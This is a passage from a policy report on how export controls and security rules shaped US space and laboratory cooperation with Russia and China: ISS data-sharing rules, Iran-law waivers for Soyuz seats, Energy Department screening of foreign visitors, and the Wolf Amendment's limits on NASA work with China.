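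Farand said that these problems had not arisen for 15 years, because the agencies had used the channel for transfers between civil servants. The problems began in 2004, when the agency was first asked to sign technical assistance agreements for its Columbus laboratory. The wording of Article 19 had not changed, so the difference was in how American officials and companies applied the export rules around it.

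### Europe's first cargo ship, 2007

The dispute became urgent as Europe prepared to launch the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a 20-tonne uncrewed cargo ship. It was to find the station and dock by itself while control centres in Toulouse, Moscow and Houston monitored it. There would be no separate test flight, though in two recent attempts at automatic rendezvous, a Japanese spacecraft had needed a month of troubleshooting before it succeeded and an American one had collided with its target.

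In December 2006 NASA's administrator, Mike Griffin, wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice asking for relief from the ITAR, but he had received no reply by 5 April 2007. The task force had urged the State Department to exempt NASA's contractors by summer 2007 so that they could deal directly with the foreign partners. It warned of delays and a possible "loss of hardware" if nothing changed, SpaceNews reported. FlightGlobal quoted a Boeing manager who considered the ITAR irrelevant to station technology that was 20 years old. That complaint did not address the task force's main concern, which was restrictions on the new vehicles.

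NASA got around the problem by using its own employees. An existing exemption let civil servants give foreigners certain technical data and help without the agreements that contractors needed. Berger's *Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission* (2007) describes how NASA trained civil servants for troubleshooting that contractors would normally have handled. William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, had said that a team of civil servants alone would give less support than he wanted. In May he reported some progress with the State Department but did not expect big changes.

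The ship launched in March 2008 and carried out docking demonstrations at the station in April. The task force may still have been right despite this success, because restrictions on conversation do most harm when something breaks and people have to improvise. But Farand knew of no major delivery that the argument over agreements had seriously delayed. The better documented effects are wasted time and a good deal of irritation among allies, whom the arms rules had not been written to keep out.

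### Iran and the ban on payments

The 1993 missile agreement was in trouble within a few years. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish a nuclear power reactor in Iran, and in 1996 reports appeared that Russian organisations were helping Iran with ballistic missiles. Congress responded with the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which both houses passed unanimously and President Clinton signed in March 2000.

Section 6 of the act barred the US government from paying the Russian space agency, or any other part of the Russian government, in connection with the station. It exempted some payments, including those needed to prevent imminent death or serious injury on board. The president could lift the ban by determining that Russia opposed the spread of such weapons to Iran and was making a sustained effort to stop it, and that its space agency had made no such transfers for at least a year. Neither Clinton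 nor George W. Bush had made that determination by 2008, when Congress took up the question again.

The ban was tolerable while the space shuttle carried American crews. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was destroyed, and in January 2004 Bush announced that the fleet would retire in 2010, which would leave Russia's Soyuz as the only way for astronauts to reach the station. Soyuz was already their lifeboat, because a shuttle could not stay docked for long, and Russia expected payment for this from 2006. NASA asked Congress for an exemption from the ban. Smith (2005), in *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)*, called this "a classic policy dilemma", because the State Department believed that Russian organisations were still spreading missile technology.

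Congress granted the exemption in 2005 and renewed it three times. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing in THUD* gives the later history.

| Year of waiver | Ran until | NASA's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | End of 2011 | The shuttle was due to retire |
| 2008 | 1 July 2016 | Russia needed 36 months to build a Soyuz |
| 2013 | End of 2020 | No American craft could carry crews |
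| 2019 | End of 2025 | New American craft were behind schedule |

Critics of the first waiver feared that the money would encourage Russia to go on selling missile technology. Supporters replied that the waiver was temporary and covered only the station. Bush signed the second waiver on 30 September 2008, weeks after Russia's military action in Georgia. The third was in force when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. If NASA had stopped using Soyuz then, it would have lost its access to the station. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) notes that nothing else had carried crews there since the shuttle's last flight in 2011.

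By July 2019 NASA had bought 70 Soyuz seats for $3.9 billion, according to inspector general figures reported by TASS, the Russian state news agency. The price ranged from about $21 million to $86 million a seat.

Neither paying Russia nor cutting it off achieved what Congress wanted. An American intelligence report covering 2006 still described Russian organisations supplying missile-related goods and know-how to Iran, among other countries. A longer ban might have had more effect, but NASA's need for Soyuz ruled one out.

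### Seats without payment

SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts in 2020, so NASA could have stopped flying on Soyuz when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia stopped selling rocket engines to US companies, and Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said the Americans would have to fly to space on broomsticks. NASA and Roscosmos still signed an agreement that July to carry each other's crews without payment. According to Interfax (2024), it provided for three Russians to fly on Crew Dragon and three Americans on Soyuz between 2022 and 2024.

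The seat exchange exists because the station has an American and a Russian half, and neither works alone. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* says that at least one person from each country has to be aboard at all times. If all the Americans flew on Crew Dragon and SpaceX had to ground it, the American half could end up with nobody to run it. Russian cargo ships also bring propellant that helps keep the station at its proper altitude, although Spaceflight Now reported that by late 2025 a SpaceX cargo craft was doing some of the work of maintaining altitude.

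The ITAR's exemption for government cooperation with Russia in space left room for the seat exchange. But according to SpaceNews, NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, told Congress in April 2023 that the cooperation would need another extension of its waiver from the Iran law, even though the agencies were now bartering seats.

Training to fly on Crew Dragon brings Russian cosmonauts close to American technology that the ITAR protect. In early December 2025 Roscosmos confirmed that it had taken the experienced cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev off SpaceX's Crew-12 mission. Meduza's *Veteran cosmonaut pulled from joint Russian–U.S. mission after allegedly photographing sensitive SpaceX* (2025) described reports, which it called unconfirmed, that he had photographed items at a SpaceX site without permission. According to Space.com's *Cosmonaut removed from SpaceX's Crew 12 mission for violating national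 security rules*, the Russian investigative site The Insider alleged that he had photographed SpaceX documents and used his phone to take classified information out, in breach of the ITAR. The Insider's source was a launch analyst, Gregory Trishkin, who cited his own contacts.

The evidence for this serious accusation is thin. If it is true, the case shows how easily a person with legitimate access can copy something, and how well the two sides limited the damage. *Russia replaces cosmonaut after alleged security breach at SpaceX facility* (Brezar, 2025) names the replacement as Andrey Fedyaev, another Russian. Fedyaev reached the station on Crew-12 in February 2026 with two Americans and a European.

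In July 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, travelled to Baikonur to see an American astronaut leave on a Soyuz. The head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, agreed there to support the station until 2030, two years beyond Russia's earlier commitment, and to continue the seat exchange. Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС* reports that Bakanov later said the United States had requested the exchange's fourth extension. A NASA spokesman confirmed the arrangement on 11 November. Profil's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026) reports that he described it as insurance against a faulty spacecraft, a medical problem or an emergency that forces one crew to leave early.

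NASA and Roscosmos engineers can share data under Article 19, but they do not always agree, even on safety. A tunnel at the end of the Russian segment has leaked air for several years, and in June 2026 five of the seven people aboard sheltered in Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for extensive repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead. The two agencies still disagree about how dangerous the leaks are.

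### Rules and dependence

People often cite the station as proof that rivals can work together if they first agree on what to share and what to protect. Article 19 helped by letting the partners join their modules without giving each other the plans to build them. Its channel between government agencies also let NASA keep working when contractors had trouble with the ITAR. The waivers of the Iran law never removed the protection of designs, since they covered payments from NASA to Russia, not rocket designs.

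But careful rules cannot explain why the partnership outlasted Russia's war with Georgia, its annexation of Crimea and its invasion of Ukraine. The United States tended to make exceptions when NASA needed Russian help. Congress kept its ban on payments for five years while the shuttle was NASA's main way to reach the station, and relaxed it only after President Bush had decided to retire the fleet. Even then, NASA's 2008 request covered Soyuz but left out Russia's Progress cargo ships, because NASA was helping American companies develop cargo craft. In the 2007 ITAR dispute, NASA had civil servants who could fill in, so the State Department was under less pressure to make an exception quickly.

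NASA and Roscosmos had also discussed a Russian part in Artemis, the American lunar programme. According to Fortune (2025), those plans fell apart while the station carried on, and Roscosmos turned to China's lunar project. Neither agency had a crew on the Moon whose safety depended on the other, as both did on the station. The comparison is imperfect, because a plan is much easier to abandon than a working laboratory, whatever the state of relations.

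NASA's dependence on Russia explains why the partnership survived better than it explains why it began. In 1993 the United States had a choice, and it put Russian modules on the critical path despite the risks because it hoped for technical help and for Russian restraint over missiles. NASA did not depend on China, which was never a partner, when American attitudes hardened. The station is therefore better evidence that governments will adapt their rules for a rival they already need than that good rules produce trust.

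Neither country should need the other to keep its crew alive once their new stations are in orbit. Russia plans to launch the first module of its own station in 2028. A U.S. bill described by the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 would keep the International Space Station going until 2032 but require NASA to start seeking two commercial replacements immediately. Bakanov said in July that the agencies intended to keep exchanging technical information about their future stations.

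## Screening foreign visitors at the United States national laboratories, 1990s to 2026

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, develop nuclear weapons and also do a good deal of open science. After the Cold War they began working with their Russian counterparts. In 1993 scientists from Los Alamos and from Sarov, where the first Soviet atomic bomb was designed, started joint experiments that used explosives to produce extremely strong magnetic fields. From 1994 American laboratories helped Russian institutes guard and keep count of their plutonium and enriched uranium. Most of this work stopped in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea.

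Meanwhile, the weapons laboratories were admitting thousands of people from rival countries without checking their backgrounds. *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, counts the background checks for visits between 1994 and 1996 from countries that the Department of Energy considered sensitive.

| Laboratory | Visits | Checks | Share checked | Russians checked | Chinese checked |
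|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 1,602 | 700 | 44% | 46% | 39% |
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 139 | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 53 | 5% | 7% | 1% |

Across the three laboratories, the department obtained checks on 199 of 1,464 Chinese visitors, according to Government Executive (1997). Los Alamos and Sandia requested so few checks because, from August 1994, the department required them only for visitors who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. It had relaxed the requirement because checks had piled up and some visits fell through while the paperwork was pending.

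The auditors documented 13 people with suspected links to foreign intelligence who entered Los Alamos or Sandia without being checked. They could not confirm that any of these visits had harmed national security. They also could not examine the question fully, because the CIA refused to give them its data on visitors and the FBI would not discuss possible espionage cases.

A bad result rarely kept a visitor out. About 4% of completed checks turned up something adverse, and the department usually let those visitors come but assigned a stricter escort, shortened the stay, or narrowed the list of buildings and topics. The department told the auditors that they overrated background checks. That was a fair objection if the purpose was to exclude spies, but hosts also needed the checks to decide what precautions to take.

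The auditors also found that hosts disagreed with the department about what was sensitive. Hosts generally assumed that anything unclassified and headed for publication was harmless. The department's export-control officials thought it depended on the visitor's country and what its scientists still lacked, which a physicist at Livermore had no way of knowing. The laboratories had flagged 72 visits as sensitive, including a three-day visit to Los Alamos in 1994 by five Russians to discuss how to guard and account for nuclear material. They had not flagged a Russian visit about detecting secret nuclear tests. Much of the cooperation was valuable because it dealt with sensitive subjects, so a rule against discussing those subjects with Russians would have ended it.

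### The Cox report, Wen Ho Lee and the moratorium

GAO told Congress in October 1998 that the problems persisted and that foreigners had been in laboratory buildings unescorted after hours. It had reported similar weaknesses ten years earlier, but Congress acted only when attention turned to Chinese espionage.

In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report concluding that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. Los Alamos had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom the FBI suspected of helping China. In April, senators had proposed barring citizens of every country on the Energy Department's sensitive list from the three weapons laboratories. AIP's *Bill Introduced to Prohibit Visits by Some Scientists to Three DOE Labs* (1999) notes that the list included India, Israel and Taiwan as well as China and Russia.

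Congress passed a moratorium in September 1999 as part of the yearly defence act, which President Clinton signed on 5 October. According to the Arms Control Association, the moratorium also barred these foreigners from contact with laboratory scientists and from using even unclassified computers. It was to end 45 days after the heads of the FBI, the CIA and the department's counterintelligence office certified that the visitor programmes met a list of security requirements. Officials granted a few waivers, but the ban disrupted the laboratories' joint work with foreign counterparts, including the Russian programmes, even though the accusations had concerned China.

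The lasting part of the law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, required a background review before any citizen of a listed country could enter a non-public area. This ended the kind of exception Los Alamos and Sandia had received.

Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised for the way the government had held him. Lee was an American citizen, so the new checks on foreign visitors would not have applied to him.

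### A Chinese researcher applies

The current rules, which took effect on 31 March 2026, are in the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), known as Order 142.3C. Suppose a Chinese citizen is finishing a doctorate in machine learning at an American university, and Argonne National Laboratory, a lab near Chicago that does not design weapons, wants to hire her for three years.

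The Order treats her as a national of a "country of risk" (currently China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus). Taking another foreign citizenship would not help much, because the definition covers anyone without US citizenship who was born in such a country, is a citizen of it, or works for or represents an organisation based there. A German born in Shanghai therefore counts as Chinese, as does a German who has always lived in Munich but works for a Chinese company. The Energy Department thus uses a birthplace test, which the Commerce Department considered for deemed exports but dropped in 2006. A green card would end her need for an export licence but would not exempt her from the Order. The Order would stop applying to her if she became a US citizen, even if she kept her Chinese ties.

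To host a foreign visitor, Argonne first files a request in the Department of Energy's tracking database, which only US citizens may use. In the request, the laboratory states what information or technology the visitor will see, which areas she will enter, why she is needed, and which part of the department's mission her work will advance.

She then fills in a questionnaire. It asks for:

- every email address and phone number she has, and any other names she has used;
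- ten years of work history without gaps, or her history since the age of 18 if that is shorter;
- her education and, if she earned a doctorate in the past ten years, how to reach her advisers;
- every citizenship she has held;
- all her publications and co-authors, her patents, and the journals she has reviewed for in the past ten years;
- who is paying for her to work in the United States;
- any money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, including through "talent programmes", which recruit scientists for a foreign state;
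- any service in such a country's military, intelligence or security services;
- any close relatives who work for such a government.

The last question could be awkward for someone from a country with a large state sector. The Order does not specify whether a mother who teaches at a state school counts. Answering yes does not disqualify the applicant, but officials may weigh it.

The questionnaire collects a great deal of information that could reveal a substantial tie, but most of it comes from the visitor herself. The main independent test is the indices check, a search of government records, and she may not start until it is complete. The Order recommends filing at least 45 days ahead but does not promise an answer by then. The department had begun tightening the process some months before the Order appeared. In December, Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told staff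 in a notice that the vetting period for people from these countries had gone from seven days to 45.

A clean result means that government agencies have no damaging information about the visitor. That is likely for a 27-year-old who has spent her adult life in graduate school, whether or not she is a risk. The check is better at catching people who have already come to the attention of the FBI or the intelligence agencies, as the 13 visitors in the 1990s had.

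### Whether her subject is on the list

Argonne also has to compare her project with the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, the Department of Energy's list of emerging research areas that no other control protects. The *S&T Risk Matrix* (2022) lists six areas: quantum information science, high-performance computing, machine learning and AI, batteries, bioscience and biotechnology, and accelerators. The *S&T Risk Matrix* (2026), in force since April, still has six. The revision before it concentrated on machine learning and AI, a field in which the department now runs a large programme of its own.

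The matrix grades topics within each of the six areas, so the area alone does not determine whether collaboration is allowed. According to a summary from Georgia Tech (2025), red topics are closed to collaboration with these countries, yellow topics are restricted and green topics are open. *Research Data Security*, a staff guide from Berkeley Lab, another of the department's laboratories, notes that most research there is unrestricted.

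If the visitor's project is unrestricted, the head of the department's field office for the site can approve the visit or delegate that power to the laboratory director, who may delegate it once more. Whoever approves the visit must be a US citizen.

If the project is restricted, the field office must first agree to take the request further. Otherwise the request ends without the department ruling on her. If it agrees, Argonne must explain in writing how admitting her benefits the United States. Her questionnaire goes to the department's intelligence office, which runs a deeper background check with other intelligence agencies. The request then passes through two levels of officials in Washington before an under secretary, or someone the under secretary has chosen, makes the final decision. This added review gives a laboratory that wants a machine-learning researcher by the autumn good reason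 to choose a Canadian instead.

Argonne must also work out whether the technology she will use needs a deemed-export licence, because an approval under the Order doesn't count as one.

### Once she is inside

Argonne wanted her for three years, but the Order allows people from sensitive countries at most two years at a time, and never longer than their visa lasts. The indices check also expires after two years. Someone from a country that isn't on the sensitive list can get four years, unless the work involves a sensitive subject or a more secure area.

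Argonne must give her a host, an employee who is responsible for her conduct and understands the work well enough to notice if she strays from it. She can't host visitors from China or any other country on the sensitive list. She also can't directly supervise a contractor employee who holds a security clearance unless a senior official grants a waiver based on an intelligence assessment. These limits could prevent her from leading a project even if she is the best scientist on it.

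Vetting continues after a visitor arrives. She must report a change of employment within 30 days. If Argonne learns something new that affects the risk, it has 30 days to consult the intelligence office and then decide whether to suspend her, remove her or let her continue.

This system is more thorough than the one GAO examined, because it relies less on the host's guess about what is sensitive and busy laboratories can no longer skip the checks. But much of its everyday protection still depends on one colleague paying attention.

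### The ban at the weapons laboratories

If Los Alamos had made the offer instead, it would probably have turned her away at the start. Congress barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (the "covered foreign nations") from parts of the weapons laboratories, effective 15 April 2025.

Accounts of the ban differ, partly because two laws are involved. The defence act for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024, created the ban by amending the screening law of 1999. The defence act for fiscal 2026, signed a year later, repealed that section and moved the ban to Title 10 of the US Code, as section 6222. The ban was already in force by then, but The Washington Times (2025) reported it as a new measure. The newspaper also said that the ban covered Energy Department facilities in general and applied to nationals of the four countries who came as inspectors for the International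 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* is narrower on both points. It applies to non-public areas that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Those areas must be at a weapons laboratory, a weapons production plant or a site that supports the navy's nuclear propulsion. The Energy Secretary may still admit green card holders, IAEA inspectors, and people taking part in non-proliferation or counter-terrorism exchanges under a binding agreement.

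Some buildings serve both weapons work and open science. The best known is the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, where lasers compress tiny fuel pellets until the atoms fuse. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the statement accompanying the 2025 act lets officials divide such a facility and apply the ban only to the weapons side.

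To let in someone the law does bar, the Secretary must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days beforehand:

1. The visit is in the national security interest.
2. The visitor will see no classified or restricted data.
3. The department has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risk.
4. The background review found no undisclosed ties to the military or intelligence services of a covered foreign nation.

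Order 142.3C describes the same ban more broadly than the statute does. It covers "any facility" of the three weapons laboratories except public areas, and it makes no exception for green card holders. A laboratory that relied on the Order alone would turn away a Chinese permanent resident whom the statute allows the Secretary to admit. The statute outranks the Order, but the person handling the visit is more likely to work from the Order.

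In Congress's view, background reviews should take no more than 15 days, a third of the lead time that the department recommends.

### How many people come

The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted a ban at all 17 laboratories. To justify it, the committee noted that the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access in fiscal 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. Congress did not adopt the ban in the 2025 act. Instead, it told the department to improve screening at every laboratory, and Order 142.3C now carries out that instruction.

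Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee returned to the subject in June 2026. Their letter to the Energy Secretary, published by Sen. Mike Lee's office (2026), gives the department's approximate figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025:

| Type of access | Number |
|---|---|
| Short visits | 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | 1,300 |
| Employment | 2,100 |
| Use of shared facilities, on site or remote | More than 5,000 |

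These numbers don't establish a trend. The 2023 total combines two countries, and the last line for 2025 counts occasions, so it may count one person many times. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reports that 28,028 Chinese nationals visited between September 2021 and August 2024, a figure it traces to Senator Joni Ernst's office. That is more than 9,000 a year from China alone, which fits the committee's 2023 total only if the two counts measured different things or the numbers varied a good deal from year to year.

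The figures also don't show what the visitors saw. Someone who sends a protein sample to be X-rayed counts the same as someone who works on a supercomputer's design. The senators themselves asked the Secretary how many Chinese nationals had access to controlled technology, which is the figure most relevant to their argument.

### The GATE Act and its critics

The senators' remedy is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2025. The House version, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), would bar citizens of the four covered nations and Cuba from all 17 laboratories and from their information and technology. It would also cancel existing approvals on the day it became law. Green card holders would be exempt. To exempt anyone else, the Secretary would have to consult the FBI and certify that the benefits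 outweighed the risks.

| | Section 6222 | Order 142.3C | GATE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Department rule | Bill |
| Countries banned | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four | The same four and Cuba |
| Where | Non-public areas supporting the weapons agency | All non-public areas of the weapons laboratories and related sites | All 17 laboratories, including remote access |
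| Green card holders | May enter | No exception in the ban | May enter |
| Congress learns of a waiver | At least 30 days before the visit | Through a written certification | Within 30 days after the waiver |

The GATE Act would ban many more people but make each exception somewhat easier to grant, because the Secretary could admit a visitor first and tell Congress afterwards.

The senators sponsoring the bill argue that China systematically seeks American technology, that it has recruited scientists from the laboratories for its weapons programmes, and that its National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to help its spies wherever they live. The last argument is the most difficult to reconcile with Order 142.3C, because an indices check searches for what a person has already done and can't reveal whether Chinese officials will ask for help later. But the law also applies to Chinese citizens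 with green cards, whom the bill exempts. That exemption makes sense only if individual circumstances, such as living permanently in America, can make a person safe enough to admit despite the legal duty, in which case officials could consider other applicants' circumstances too.

When the Senate committee proposed its ban in 2024, an Energy Department spokesperson told Ambrose that it would have "a significant impact on our national laboratories" (*US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing*, 2024). The Biden White House objected even to the narrower ban at the weapons laboratories. It argued that the existing screening was designed to identify threatening visitors, and that a ban would make it much harder to talk to Chinese and Russian experts about stopping the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Congress partly met that objection by exempting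 exchanges under binding agreements.

The scientific case for admitting foreign visitors is that they bring skills the laboratories want, as GAO accepted in 1997 even while it criticised the checks. The GATE Act would quickly test that argument. Some of the 2,100 Chinese employees hold green cards, but the rest would immediately lose access unless the Secretary signed a waiver for each of them. Neither the letter nor the bill includes an estimate of how their absence would affect the laboratories' work, and the department gave no figures with its warning in 2024. The sponsors have evidence that China wants the laboratories' knowledge, including a record of former laboratory staff moving to Chinese military programmes. Their evidence that a ban on ordinary visitors would stop China from getting that knowledge is weaker.

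In June 2026 the Senate sponsors complained that Democrats were blocking the bill in committee, according to EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). The narrower ban became law as part of an annual defence act, and Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 act in November.

### The ways in

For all its restrictions, Order 142.3C leaves several openings for people from rival countries, and some are wide.

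The widest exemption from the Risk Matrix review covers research under a user agreement at user facilities, the large shared machines, such as X-ray sources and particle accelerators, on which outside scientists can get time. It does not apply at weapons laboratories. Argonne's supercomputers are a user facility. A Chinese researcher who needs an under secretary's approval to join a restricted AI project there could apply for time on the supercomputers to do similar work of her own without a Risk Matrix review. She would still have to pass an indices check, and export controls would still apply. The department may have judged that a visitor who brings her own project learns less than one who joins the laboratory's. That is less reassuring in AI than in most fields, because much of what an AI researcher needs is time on a powerful computer.

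A second exemption applies to formal international collaborations. If a country belongs to a project that the department sponsors under a government agreement, its scientists can receive the project's technical data and results without individual approval. The Order gives the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile, as examples. The exemption covers only information that the project generates and that the partners have agreed to share. Scientists who want to visit the laboratory in person still go through the normal checks. The space station partners agreed to a similar arrangement in Article 19, but their duty to share also covered data that a partner had brought with it.

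The department can also approve a whole category of restricted requests at once, such as those made under an agreement between governments. The relevant under secretary decides, in line with White House security policy. This could spare the partners in a joint project from arguing over every engineer, but the Order sets no criteria for these approvals and doesn't entitle the other country to one. However, officials must apply the law behind the matrix consistently with American obligations under international agreements, according to the text on FindLaw.

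The Order does not cover unclassified meetings abroad, so a Livermore physicist can talk to a Russian colleague in Vienna without filing a request for him. Export controls still limit what the physicist may tell him.

Nuclear inspectors have the clearest exemption. The United States lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites under a safeguards agreement, and both the Order and section 6222 allow those inspections. The law does not exclude inspectors from the four covered nations. A Russian IAEA inspector may therefore inspect a building that would be closed to him as a visiting scientist.

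The exemption for non-proliferation work covers only exchanges under a treaty or another binding agreement, but much of the American and Russian cooperation of the 1990s grew out of direct contact between laboratories. Today, five Russians could spend three days in a closed part of Los Alamos discussing how to guard plutonium only if the two governments had a binding agreement, or if the Energy Secretary justified each visitor's access to Congress a month before they arrived.

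## The Wolf Amendment and NASA's dealings with China, 2011 to 2026

NASA shares a space station with Russia, but since 2011 Congress has ruled out anything comparable with China through the Wolf Amendment. It is named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who then chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. In a foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), Wolf says he wrote it because of China's human rights abuses, its lack of transparency, and its efforts to acquire foreign technology for its armed forces. He left Congress in 2015, but both parties have kept renewing it every year.

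### The text in force

The current version of the Wolf Amendment is section 526 of Public Law 119-74, the spending act for fiscal 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) prints it in full.

The Wolf Amendment begins "None of the funds made available by this Act", so it restricts spending. It applies only to NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). An American astronomer commits no offence by working with a Chinese colleague, and may do so on another agency's grant. The ban does not cover the National Science Foundation, which is funded by the same act, but a nearby section requires the foundation to report to Congress every quarter on official trips to China.

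The two agencies may not use the money to plan or carry out a bilateral "policy, program, order, or contract of any kind" with "China or any Chinese-owned company". NASA passes the restriction on to universities through the terms of its grants. Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China* tells researchers that, under the restriction, they may not write joint papers with people who work for a Chinese university, company or government body, or share NASA-funded data with them directly, even through a computer system. The same limits apply to anyone who receives part of the grant. When it submits the proposal, the university has to attest that it will comply.

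The restriction therefore depends on a person's employer. A Chinese citizen employed by Ohio State can work on a NASA grant, but his only partner on it can't be an American employed by Peking University. The Energy Department's Order 142.3C, by contrast, covers the Chinese citizen and exempts the American.

The word "bilateral" narrows the ban most, but the act doesn't define it. NASA counts a paper as bilateral if all its authors work in the United States or China. Adding a Canadian author can take the same research outside the ban, although the Chinese author learns just as much.

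A separate paragraph forbids NASA to spend money hosting "official Chinese visitors" at any facility it owns or uses. That paragraph does not include the word "bilateral", so it may bar NASA from hosting a Chinese official even at a meeting of 20 countries in a NASA building. NASA staff could still meet the same official at the United Nations in Vienna.

| Activity | Under section 526 |
|---|---|
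| NASA and China's space agency design a telescope | Barred unless NASA certifies it |
| Both agencies join a UN discussion of space debris in Vienna | Allowed |
| NASA hosts a Chinese official at a meeting of 20 countries | Barred unless NASA certifies it |
| A Chinese citizen employed in Ohio works on a NASA grant | Allowed |
| A NASA grant pays for a joint study by researchers in Ohio and Beijing | Barred unless NASA certifies it |

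### Who has to agree to an exception

The ban does not apply if a later law specifically authorises an activity, or if NASA or OSTP certifies it. Before certifying an activity, NASA or OSTP must consult the FBI. It must then declare that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that nobody will knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must send the certification to the Appropriations Committees of both houses and to the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, stating the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and date.

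Under the statute, NASA or OSTP certifies an activity after consulting the FBI and notifies the committees. Neither the FBI nor the committees have a formal veto, and a certified activity needs no vote in Congress. Wolf himself describes the process differently in his foreword, writing that Congress had to authorise the work and the FBI had to certify it. On its web page for the report, the House Select Committee on China likewise refers to authorisation "from Congress and the FBI". The report's executive summary treats congressional authorisation and FBI certification as alternatives.

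In practice, an agency would be rash to certify something over the objections of the legislators who write its budget. NASA must also find "no risk" under the act, and cannot argue that a small risk is worth taking. On a strict reading, hardly any joint engineering could pass, but an exchange of data that both sides are about to publish could pass quite easily.

The 2011 text had no certification procedure, so OSTP could not lawfully work with China until Congress passed a new act allowing it, but OSTP went ahead without one.

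### OSTP's dinner in May 2011

The first version of the clause became law on 15 April 2011. Between 6 and 10 May, OSTP's director, John Holdren, took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington, on subjects including China's procurement rules, intellectual property and climate science. On 8 May his office gave a dinner and invited six Chinese guests. OSTP put the cost of the week at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

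OSTP had worked with China for decades under a 1979 science agreement that names it as the American side's "executive agent", and Holdren had signed the latest extension in January 2011. When his lawyers asked whether the new clause barred this work, the Justice Department replied that it mostly did not. Its *Unconstitutional Restrictions on Activities of the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) argues that the president alone conducts diplomacy, which includes choosing who speaks for him. Because Congress can't take that power away by a direct order, it can't do it by withholding money from one of his negotiators either. The department extended this protection to preparatory work, hotel bills, translation, and even small gifts and meals for visiting delegations.

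Wolf had asked GAO the same question, and GAO decided against the White House. *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Armstrong, 2011) presented GAO's opinion to a House subcommittee. GAO found the clause's wording plain, and OSTP did not deny that it had done what the clause prohibited. GAO also found that OSTP had broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided, because Congress had left it no money for bilateral meetings with China. GAO declined to rule on the constitutional question, which it considered a matter for the courts, and it knew of no court that had considered the clause.

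GAO and the Justice Department could both be right, because GAO had decided what the ban's wording meant and the Justice Department had decided how far it could bind the president. Holdren relied on the Justice Department's conclusion. Wolf also pressed his view through OSTP's budget. According to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*, his subcommittee proposed giving the office $3 million for the following year, less than half its $6.6 million budget, because of its "disregard" for the ban.

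The Justice Department also accepted that the clause was valid in other uses. For example, it said Congress could refuse to let OSTP pay to take part in a conference where American businesses would work out how to meet energy-efficiency targets agreed with China, even if OSTP had negotiated the targets. By the same reasoning, a president could send his science adviser to negotiate a joint research body with Beijing, and Congress could then forbid the adviser's office to spend any money on running it.

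### An arrest at Langley and a conference at Ames

In March 2013 federal agents arrested Bo Jiang, a Chinese citizen who worked for a contractor at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, as he tried to leave the country. Wolf had publicly questioned whether Jiang had been given improper access to American technology. Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* reports that the computer and other devices he was carrying held no sensitive information. According to SpaceNews, NASA's inspector general, Paul Martin, told a House hearing on 13 March that the agency's counterintelligence experts did not think the case was espionage. Martin still agreed to look into security across NASA.

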